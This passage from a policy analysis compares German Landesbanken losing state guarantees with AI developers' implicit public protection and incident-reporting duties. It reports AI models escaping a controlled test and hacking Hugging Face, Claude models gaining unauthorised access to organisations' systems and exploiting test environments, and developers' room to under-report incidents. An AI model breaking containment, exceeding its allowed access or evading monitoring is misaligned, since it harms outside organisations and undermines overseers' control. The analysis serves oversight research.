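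The end of the guarantees made the Landesbanken look riskier to lenders, as the tail-risk channel requires. Fischer and colleagues compared the credit rating before the guarantee ended with the first rating afterwards for each of the eight Landesbanken in their sample. Ratings fell by four to six notches at four of the banks and by two or three at the other four. The agencies' separate ratings of the banks' financial strength without outside support did not differ significantly between 2001 and 2005, so the downgrades seem to reflect the loss of state backing rather than weaker banks.

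Dantas and colleagues found that the Landesbanken then smoothed more. A general trend in European banking could not easily explain both this rise and the earlier fall in the euro countries, but two unrelated causes could have produced them.

The Landesbanken result rests on very few banks. Germany had eleven Landesbanken in 2001, and several years of accounts from each do not amount to many independent cases. A few banks with unusual problems could strongly influence the estimate. None of the Landesbanken observations includes data on non-performing loans.

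The protection also ended gradually. Landesbanks could keep issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005. After that, according to Fischer and colleagues, a weaker implicit guarantee replaced the explicit one, because the banks stayed in public ownership and were large enough for their failure to threaten others.

The timing of this gradual withdrawal fits poorly with the tail-risk explanation. In Dantas and colleagues' model, managers smooth income in order to sell debt at a better price. Between 2001 and 2005, however, they could still sell state-guaranteed debt, and its buyers had little reason to care how steady the bank's income was. Managers might plausibly have started smoothing early to build a good record for the lenders they would face later, but the model does not include this motive.

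Any rise in smoothing from 2005 onwards would coincide with new international accounting standards. The main standard on provisions, IAS 39, let banks make provisions only for losses that had already occurred by the date of the accounts, while the older German rules had given managers considerable leeway. As Dantas and colleagues argue, the change should have made smoothing harder, so it does not easily explain why smoothing increased. They also ran a check to account for German banks that had adopted some of the standards early.

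The study gives two reasons for examining the Landesbanken and not the savings banks, which lost the same guarantees. The first is that savings banks relied on deposits, which remained insured, while Landesbanken relied on bonds. This fits Liu (2017), which found that banks funded more by retail deposits than by wholesale money, such as loans from other institutions, used provisions less to manage their earnings. The second reason, that savings banks had no private shareholders, is less convincing. Each Landesbank belonged to at least one German state and to the savings banks of its region, so it too was largely publicly owned. If public ownership weakens the motive to smooth, it should have done so at the Landesbanken as well.

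### Other causes of a change in smoothing

Banks also change how much they smooth when provisioning or capital rules change, even if guarantees stay the same. *Income smoothing management and loan loss provisions in the banking system* (Gómez-Ortega, Licerán-Gutiérrez and Horno-Bueno, 2023) studied 2005 to 2020 and found that smoothing fell after the Bank of Spain tightened its provisioning rules in 2012. The study compared one period with another, so Spain's banking crisis, which also peaked in 2012, may have contributed to the fall.

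*Does Basel II affect the Market Valuation of Discretionary Loan Loss Provisions?* (Hamadi, Heinen and colleagues, 2016) compares two groups of banks in 24 European countries. These countries adopted Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, in 2008. Some banks could then use their own risk models to calculate the requirement, while others had to use a standard method. Smoothing fell at the banks that used their own models relative to the others.

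Disclosure can have a similar effect. Banks appear to smooth less once they have to publish how they set their provisions, even without pressure from stock markets. Their provisions also predict future losses better, which suggests that scrutiny from depositors and the public can discipline managers.

These changes came too late to explain the fall in smoothing after 1999, and they would have moved smoothing at the Landesbanken in the opposite direction from the one observed. But they show that smoothing responds to fairly ordinary changes in rules and scrutiny. Government monitoring, rather than tail risk, could therefore still explain both episodes, and only a direct measure of how closely officials monitored the banks could distinguish the two explanations.

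### Did the Landesbanken have more risk to hide?

Dantas and colleagues favour the tail-risk explanation partly because they expect guarantees to encourage risk-taking. A bank that loses its guarantee should therefore take less risk, which by itself would lead it to smooth its income less. They argue that since the Landesbanken smoothed more, the loss of protection against disasters must have outweighed the fall in risk. This argument holds only if the Landesbanken's risk did fall.

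German savings banks took less risk after they lost their state guarantees. Gropp and colleagues studied 452 of them from 1996 to 2006, using the accounts of 87,702 business borrowers. The savings banks dropped their riskiest borrowers, and borrower risk fell more among new borrowers than existing ones, which suggests stricter lending standards. The change was greater at savings banks that had been riskier beforehand, while risk rose among other German banks in the same years. Investors noticed the loss of the guarantee too, since interest rates on savings banks' bonds rose when the news came out and those on other banks' bonds did not.

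Fischer and colleagues found the opposite at the Landesbanken. They examined 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008. Nearly all the loans were syndicated, meaning shared by several lenders, and about a quarter had a Landesbank as a lead arranger. They measured borrower quality with a Z-score, which combines figures from a company's accounts and is higher for safer companies. They expressed each borrower's score relative to that of the average German company.

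| Lead arranger | Before July 2001 | After July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Landesbank | −0.10 | −0.63 |
| Other banks only | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The Landesbanken moved to weaker borrowers, while other banks did not. After adjusting for loan and company characteristics, Fischer and colleagues estimate the relative decline in borrower quality at between 0.385 and 0.562. The Landesbanken did not charge for the extra risk, and their interest rates fell by 27 to 66 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to those of other banks. They also kept a larger share of each loan, and their borrowers' finances kept deteriorating in the years after the loan.

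Fischer and colleagues explain this by the bank's franchise value, which is the present value of its expected future profits. A bank with a high franchise value has a lot to lose by failing. The 2001 agreement lowered the Landesbanken's franchise value because they would soon have to pay more for funding. During the transition period, they could still borrow cheaply from lenders who had no reason to object to the risk. The four banks that would suffer the largest downgrades shifted furthest towards risky borrowers, as expected under this explanation.

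The transition period can't be the whole explanation, because savings banks had the same four years and became more cautious. But savings banks were small, served local customers and had almost no off-balance-sheet business, while the Landesbanken were large international banks that relied on the bond market. Syndicated loans to larger companies may also be unrepresentative of the Landesbanken's lending. Still, the evidence from the Landesbanken is more relevant here than the evidence from savings banks.

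If Fischer and colleagues are right, a Landesbank that lost its guarantee had two new reasons to smooth its income: lenders cared more about its risk, and it had more risk to conceal. Either reason would then predict the increase in smoothing that Dantas and colleagues found, so the increase does not show that tail risk was the stronger influence, or even that it was needed to explain the result.

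Extra risk would not automatically raise b, the measured amount of smoothing. Even if a bank's income swung twice as widely, b would rise only if managers shifted a larger share of each swing. *Hands in the Cookie Jar*, a study of American bank failures, suggests that weak banks do something like this, since failing banks managed their earnings significantly more than others. Those banks had insured depositors, so protecting depositors evidently doesn't remove every motive to manage earnings. Managers may, for example, be trying to keep a regulator from closing the bank.

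Riskier lending could also raise b without any attempt to mislead. A Landesbank that expanded its risky lending in a profitable year would need larger provisions that year, so income and provisions would rise together. Data on bad loans might reveal this, but the Landesbanken sample has none.

Comparing Landesbanken by the size of their downgrades would do little to separate the explanations. The banks with the largest downgrades lost the most protection but also took on the most extra risk, so under either explanation they should have increased their smoothing most.

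Comparing the Landesbanken with competing German banks is also difficult, because the withdrawal of the Landesbanken's guarantees may have changed their competitors' behaviour. *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, which covers banks in OECD countries, finds that guarantees strongly increase risk-taking at the protected banks' competitors, but finds no evidence of an increase at the protected banks themselves. If the withdrawal did affect the Landesbanken's competitors, the comparison would mix the effects on both groups.

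Some of the Landesbanken's greatest risks would not have shown up in their yearly income. Fischer and colleagues found that almost all Landesbanken sponsored off-balance-sheet vehicles that bought mortgage-backed and similar securities with short-term borrowed money. Seven Landesbanken sponsored 8.4% of the world market for this kind of borrowing in 2006, a year before that market collapsed.

The savings banks would provide a better test of tail risk because their lending became safer. If they smoothed more after losing their guarantees, extra risk could not be the reason. Any increase in smoothing might be small, since most of their funding came from insured depositors, and Gropp and colleagues found that they moved further towards insured deposits and equity after 2001. But they had issued some bonds, and the buyers clearly cared about the guarantee. No independent team appears to have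 published this test or repeated either of the original ones.

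## What public protection do AI developers have or expect?

The Landesbanken had a legal guarantee with a publicly known end date. AI developers appear to have nothing comparable. As of December 2026, their protection in the United States, where most of the debate has taken place, consists largely of unfinished bills and talks, plus a belief that the government would step in if things went badly enough.

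| Kind of protection | Who gains | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Lenders, and through them the borrower | OpenAI asked for guarantees for equipment makers in October 2025 and disclaimed any for its own data centres |
| Rescue of a failing developer | Its investors | The White House ruled this out in November 2025 |
| Public stake | The state as part-owner; other investors only if the state later defends its stake | Early talks in July 2026 |
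| Liability shield | The developer facing claims, and so its investors | An Illinois bill stalled in May 2026 |
| Emergency response | Victims first; the developer if the response limits the damage or the state doesn't recover the cost | Nobody has promised it, but a large disaster would probably bring it |

### The "backstop" remark

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that a federal "backstop" could help attract investment in data centres. Many people took this as a request for taxpayers to guarantee the company's debts. Friar soon said the word had "muddied the point". A day after her remark, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". If OpenAI got its plans wrong, he added, "that's on us", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025).

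David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". In Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025), unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop.

Altman did not rule out other kinds of government help. In a submission to the White House on October 27, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. It had also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers of electrical equipment such as transformers. Such a guarantee protects the manufacturer's lenders. An AI developer gets its equipment sooner, but its own lenders still lose their money if the developer fails.

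Senator Elizabeth Warren was more critical of the same requests. In a November 18 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that the guarantees could prop up OpenAI's risky investments in data centres. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three times its revenue. Warren suspected that the company was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until the government had no choice but to pay. She asked whether officials had prepared "an explicit or implicit backstop" for any AI firm.

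Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and her letter offers no direct evidence of such a strategy. But a company can become too important to fail without planning to. The official denials are weak evidence against a backstop, since investors can still count on an implicit guarantee that the state denies.

### Public stakes in AI companies

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. The government might also take 5% of other developers, and the plan may need an act of Congress. President Trump had confirmed the discussions in June, saying that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing".

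Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own far more, with a 50% share in the leading AI companies. His bill, which he released in June 2026, would put a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. An independent commission would manage the shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

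Neither plan is a backstop in itself. A government that accepts shares promises nothing to the company's lenders, and shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy. Ownership might still make a rescue more likely, because the state would lose money and be embarrassed if the company collapsed. Ownership seems to have had this effect for the Landesbanken after 2005, but a 5% stake is a much weaker link to the state than the Landesbanken had.

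A stake would also give the state a financial interest in good news about the company. If a safety incident cut the value of an $852 billion company by 10%, the state would lose about $4.3 billion on a 5% stake.

### Did the president rescue Nvidia?

The nearest thing to a test of the government's intentions came in November 2026 and involved a chipmaker, not an AI developer. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips many developers use to train their systems, resigned on November 12 after reports about his personal conduct, and the stock market slumped. Trump pressed for his return, including by calling in to a board meeting. The board had said days after the resignation that it was not considering reinstating Huang, but it did so on November 23. Trump said, "I convinced them" (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*).

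*Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) places the episode alongside the administration's interventions at Intel and U.S. Steel, which one expert called "chaotic state capitalism". *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that "Jensen is too big to fail", a phrase that helped start a dispute over what had happened. *The NVIDIA Bailout* (Siegler, 2026) compares the episode to the emergency fixes of the financial crisis but acknowledges that Nvidia had not failed. *'Too Big to Fail'?* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports warnings from Sanders and the former labor secretary Robert Reich that the episode could set the stage for a taxpayer bailout.

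It was not a rescue in the strict sense, because Nvidia wasn't failing and the account by Curi and colleagues mentions no public money. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials offered the company assurances before the reinstatement, but this is the least clear part of the case. A promise of financial support would bring the case closer to a backstop, whereas a promise about, say, an investigation would not.

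The episode could still lead investors to expect more help, since they saw Trump act quickly when trouble at an AI company hurt the market. But his reasons for helping Nvidia may not extend to AI developers, so a lender to OpenAI or Anthropic can't count on similar help. According to Curi and colleagues, Trump and Vice President Vance valued Huang as a champion of open models, which they saw as a cheaper and more controllable alternative to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump also owned between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia holdings at the end of 2025.

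### Charity hazard

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a general reason for firms to expect government help that nobody has promised. Before a disaster, a government wants firms to believe it won't cover any losses, so that they take care. Afterwards, refusing to pay could damage the economy or leave victims without relief, so the government pays. Firms can anticipate this, and since governments often fail to charge for the protection, firms have less reason to be careful. Trout calls this form of moral hazard "charity hazard", and economists also know it as the Samaritan's dilemma.

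Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard among AI developers:

1. An AI disaster could be large enough to force the government to respond.
2. The government must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that it would prop the industry up after such a shock.

Trout considers the first condition "certainly satisfied" until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about, such as a criminal using AI to build a biological weapon or AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. This seems fair, because the condition requires only that such a disaster be possible. Trout thinks the second condition is increasingly likely to be met, since administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as critical. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a professional interest in the case for insurance, but the argument about commitment is standard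 and doesn't depend on that interest.

Public help could take forms other than a bailout, such as emergency work to contain the damage, relief for victims, or cheap loans and government contracts to restart the industry. Loans and contracts protect investors, while containment and relief help victims first. How much containment and relief also help the developer depends on the size of the damage and who ultimately pays.

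The developer in the earlier example has $3 billion in assets and faces $10 billion in claims. If a fast public response halves the harm to $5 billion, the owners still lose everything, but if it cuts the harm to $2 billion, the firm survives with $1 billion. A public response therefore protects the owners only when it brings claims below the firm's assets, and only to the extent that the state doesn't charge the firm for the response.

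Trout's brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that public charity there was quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds. Trout calls for research into how often governments help when a disaster has a clearly responsible party, the case that matters most for a developer with a dangerous incident to report.

An AI accident could also provoke a regulatory backlash, and Trout accepts that the more one expects a backlash, the less one should expect a bailout. A government could still impose strict rules on the industry and lend it money at the same time. But rescuing the owners of a company whose system had just killed people would be much harder to defend than rescuing a company that had borrowed too much.

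### Would other developers take a failed one's place?

The main counterargument appeared within two days of Friar's remark. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argued that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail, because a technology company is a group of talented people who can work elsewhere if it fails. This nearly happened at OpenAI when its board fired Altman and almost every employee threatened to move to Microsoft. Sacks made a similar point about the industry, saying that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier (most advanced) models and that "if one fails, others will take its place."

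This is a good argument against rescuing one developer that fails alone. Customers could switch, and rivals could hire its staff and take over its data centres. The argument is weaker if several developers fail together, perhaps because funding dries up or one company's disaster frightens customers away from all of them. The argument also leaves out creditors. Warren's letter describes OpenAI's investments as resting on tens of billions of dollars of debt and increasingly complex deals, and a new developer would not repay the failed one's lenders. If their losses threatened other companies, the government might step in to protect the lenders.

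Albergotti also quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks a backstop "is not as insane as it sounds". AI infrastructure is expensive and slow to build, and Hashim argues that if officials believe winning a race with China is existential, that belief leads to public funding.

These positions are more compatible than they look, because Trout's second condition concerns the industry, while Sacks was talking about individual companies. A government could support the industry through a general crash and still let any one developer fail. It could also keep a failed developer's systems running under new owners, which would protect customers but wipe out the shareholders. In both cases, a developer's investors would have some protection against a crash that hit everyone, but little against ruin caused by the developer's own system. Safety incident reports mainly provide information about the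 second danger. The arguments over data centres and Nvidia's shares were about financial rescues, so even a firm belief in such a rescue would not show that investors feel safe from an AI disaster.

### What the price of debt could show

Politicians' statements are poor evidence of what investors expect. The interest rates that lenders accept would be better. Lenders charge a risky borrower more than a safe one, and the difference, called the spread, is roughly

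spread ≈ d × L × (1 − g)

where d is the chance of default in a year, L is the share of the loan that lenders lose in a default, and g is the chance that the state repays them. Suppose d is 5% and L is 60%. Lenders who expect no rescue want a spread of 3 percentage points. If they accept 1.8 points, they are behaving as though the chance of a rescue were 40%.

Nobody knows d, the chance of default, for a young company in a new industry. Lenders who put it at 3% and expected no rescue would also accept 1.8 points. The formula also omits the extra return that lenders want for bearing risk.

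Bank researchers have worked around this problem. Fischer and colleagues could compare credit ratings that counted state support with ratings that left it out, and a similar pair of ratings for an AI developer would be the most direct evidence of an expected rescue. Gropp and colleagues studied how bond rates moved on news about a guarantee. The days around Friar's remark would suit that method, because the prospect of public support rose on one day and fell on the next. If investors had believed the remark, yields on debt that depended on OpenAI's success should have fallen and then risen again.

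Share prices are less useful for judging whether investors expect public protection. Nvidia's stock rose sharply after Huang's return, but shareholders may have thought that he ran the company well. The debt of Google or Meta would also be of little use, because their advertising income makes default unlikely whatever happens to their AI work.

The most relevant test for incident reporting would track a developer's credit spread after a serious safety incident. The spread should barely move if lenders expect a rescue even after a disaster, but also if they think the incident was trivial, so the test would need several incidents of different severity.

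Warren's letter relies on analysts' worries that OpenAI had become too big to fail, and Trout relies on how administrations view the industry. Neither measures what lenders expect. An implicit guarantee for the largest developers is plausible, but these arguments don't show how large it would be.

### Bills that would limit damage claims

The most explicit protection proposed for AI developers is from lawsuits. Under SB 3444, a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026, the developer of a frontier model "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) describes these as catastrophic harms, including deaths and serious injuries. The bill covers models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

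Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The developer could instead meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so a merely careless developer would keep its protection.

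The shield is more generous to the firm than a liability cap. If a developer had $3 billion in assets and faced $10 billion in claims, a $1 billion cap would save its owners $2 billion. The shield would save them all $3 billion, and the victims would receive nothing from the developer. Its lenders would gain too, because the barred claims could not bankrupt it. The state would pay nothing in either case.

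OpenAI supported SB 3444. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable for certain harms to children and create a system for reporting catastrophic incidents. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and on May 22 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly. A separate Illinois bill on audits and safety reporting got further and was awaiting the governor's signature in June. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, that bill gives private citizens no right to sue under it. This protects developers much less than a liability shield would, because an injured person may still be able to sue on other grounds.

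Most recent proposals in Congress would not limit damages. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that would suspend some state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as barring states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Most American damage claims would probably survive that wording, because they rest on general state law about negligence and defective products, which doesn't target AI. The wording might, however, block a shield like the one in Illinois.

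A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would place a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the House draft, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). These were all drafts when the reports appeared. If Congress overrides state AI laws, the effect on developers will depend both on any protection from claims it gives them and on whether it removes the states' reporting duties.

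## What must AI developers report, and what can they delay or leave out?

The state reporting duties that Congress might override are limited. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, but California's law did not require either company to report it. Developers have the most freedom before any reporting deadline begins, when they decide how hard to look for incidents and whether what they find is serious enough to count. Outsiders can estimate how many incidents are missing from a developer's record only by comparing it with a second, independent list, and no good one seems to exist yet.

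### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) treats four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
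- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

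Under this definition, deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that can count before anyone suffers harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". That excludes most near misses, which Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, regard as a valuable source of learning.

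A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to give the date of discovery, so an official who has only the required details can't check whether the developer met the 15-day deadline.

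The public will see very little of these reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. According to CalMatters, even the versions that reach legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, with the first due on January 1, 2027.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI was valued at about $850 billion in March 2026, so a $1 million fine is unlikely to decide whether a large developer reports an embarrassing incident. The reactions of customers, lenders and courts matter far more, and a backstop could soften some of those reactions.

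New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with shorter deadlines.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Main deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| First public summary | January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

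The change in when the deadline starts may matter more than the change in its length. Under New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin once a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until it is certain. New York's law became weaker in other ways before it took effect. Amendments signed in March cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also removed the law's protections for whistleblowers, who are among the people most likely to expose a suppressed incident.

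On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start in 2028. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that auditors will check whether a developer followed the required procedures and not whether its models are safe. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. Auditors could still review incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

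The European Union has two sets of rules. The more relevant one is a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. According to METR, companies must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. Companies have had to comply since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026.

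The other set, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but that an amending package, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The July 2026 disclosures

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on July 16 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI could therefore no longer keep the whole episode quiet, so its announcement is weak evidence of how it would treat an incident that nobody else had noticed.

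The five days between the announcements don't show how long OpenAI had known. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes a breakout lasting months before the hack, so OpenAI may have had earlier events to find. Two days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised a technical report after its review but gave no date.

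Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a much clearer timeline. It describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the incidents occurred |
| July 21 | OpenAI made its disclosure |
| July 23 | Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and found possible cases |
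| July 24 | Anthropic had identified all three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notified its testing partner and the affected organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic published its account |

The earliest incident went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, but Anthropic published its account a week after starting to look. If SB 53 had applied, Anthropic would have had to report by about August 7. A 72-hour rule would have moved the deadline to July 26 or 27.

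This case is better evidence than OpenAI's that a developer will disclose an incident without being forced to. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Still, the incident might have become public anyway. Once Anthropic had told its testing partner and the victims, any of them could have gone public, and OpenAI's announcement had made people curious about other developers. Admitting a failure may also be less embarrassing just after a rival has admitted a worse one.

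California did not require either disclosure. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the OpenAI incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Constantin likewise reports that none of the summer's incidents, including a similar one at Meta, triggered the law. They were cyberattacks by AI systems, one of the dangers legislators had in mind, but they caused no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. The rule about deception might have required disclosure, but someone would have had to show both that the model had deceived its own developer and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

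The reporting duty is less clear in Europe. A break-in at another company could plausibly count as a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to property. However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI was testing its models internally, and one of the three Claude models was an internal research model. The exclusion could therefore leave incidents outside the reporting rules at the stage when developers test their most capable systems with the fewest safeguards.

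OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after its disclosure it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside party's security and expose that party's confidential information. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

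The request may have been sincere, but it was also in OpenAI's interest. Disclosing its own incident had already hurt the company's reputation, and a wider law would make its competitors disclose theirs. Under the proposed definition, developers would still not have to report a model that escaped its test environment but threatened no outsider's data. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), also concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 appears not to have changed by December 2026.

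### Five decisions that shape the record

A developer makes at least five decisions that affect what appears in its safety record and when. Some of these decisions can only delay a report, while others can keep an incident out of the record permanently.

| Decision | Can it delay a report? | Can it keep an incident out? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to look | Yes, until someone looks | Yes, if nobody ever does |
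| What counts as one incident | Not usually | Yes, if splitting takes each part below the legal threshold |
| How severe it was | Yes, during the investigation | Yes, if the developer rates it below the threshold |
| When it was discovered | Yes | Not by itself |
| Whether to publish | Yes | Yes, from the public but not from the regulator |

A developer that doesn't look for incidents may have none to report, and under all three state laws the deadline starts only when it learns something. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found unauthorised access in six of them, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had previously run automated reviews on generally only a sample of its test transcripts.

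Sampling is a poor way to find such rare events. A developer that reviews a random 10% of its runs and recognises every breach it sees would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of finding at least one of the six runs. Its chance of finding all three incidents, one of which involved four runs, would be about 0.3%. No law would have penalised Anthropic for missing them. Unlike a shorter deadline, OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models in training would reduce developers' freedom to miss incidents without penalty.

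The number of incidents a developer reports depends partly on how it groups them. Anthropic grouped its six runs into three incidents because four of them affected the same organisation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers all three together. Each way of counting is defensible, but a developer that reported six incidents would look twice as accident-prone as one that reported three.

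Merging incidents makes a record look milder, but splitting them can distort it more because SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold applies to a single incident. If a model carried out four linked cyberattacks that each did $300 million of damage, a developer that treated them as one $1.2 billion incident would have to report it. If the developer treated them as four incidents, it might report none, because each would fall below the threshold.

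A developer's first report may understate an incident's severity, because severity and cause take time to establish. In July, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A month later it attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic published the more serious assessment voluntarily. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after its first report can amend it but doesn't have to. The EU code is stricter. It calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of its resolution.

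A developer that honestly but wrongly rates an incident as too minor to report may also escape punishment for its public statements. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

**When it was discovered.** Anthropic found possible cases one day and had identified all three incidents the next, so it hardly mattered which day counted as discovery. The date would matter more if an automated monitor raised an alarm and an employee dismissed it. Anthropic says reviewers dismissed some monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If the same thing happened with a reportable incident, a Californian developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when someone reopened the case. That argument would be harder in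 New York or Illinois, where the dismissed alarm might already have given the developer grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

A developer can obey every state reporting law and still tell the public nothing, because the reports are confidential and the summaries will not name companies. According to CalMatters, only three of the 13 companies that a Stanford group studied in 2025 regularly reported incidents. Developers also choose how much detail to publish. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its models had exploited various faults in its internal test environments without compromising any outside system. It did not say how many times this had happened, although a full safety record would include such near misses.

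### Estimating how many incidents are missing

An outsider can estimate how complete a developer's incident record is by checking what share of the incidents on another list also appear in it. Ecologists use the same arithmetic, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a developer lists 12 incidents and an outsider lists 10, with six appearing on both lists. The outsider found six of the developer's 12, or half. If the outsider is equally good at finding the rest, then the 10 incidents on the outsider's list are about half of all that occurred, so there were about 20. In general,

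total ≈ (developer's count × outsider's count) / number on both lists = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The two lists together contain 16 different incidents, so about four are on neither. The developer's list is missing about eight.

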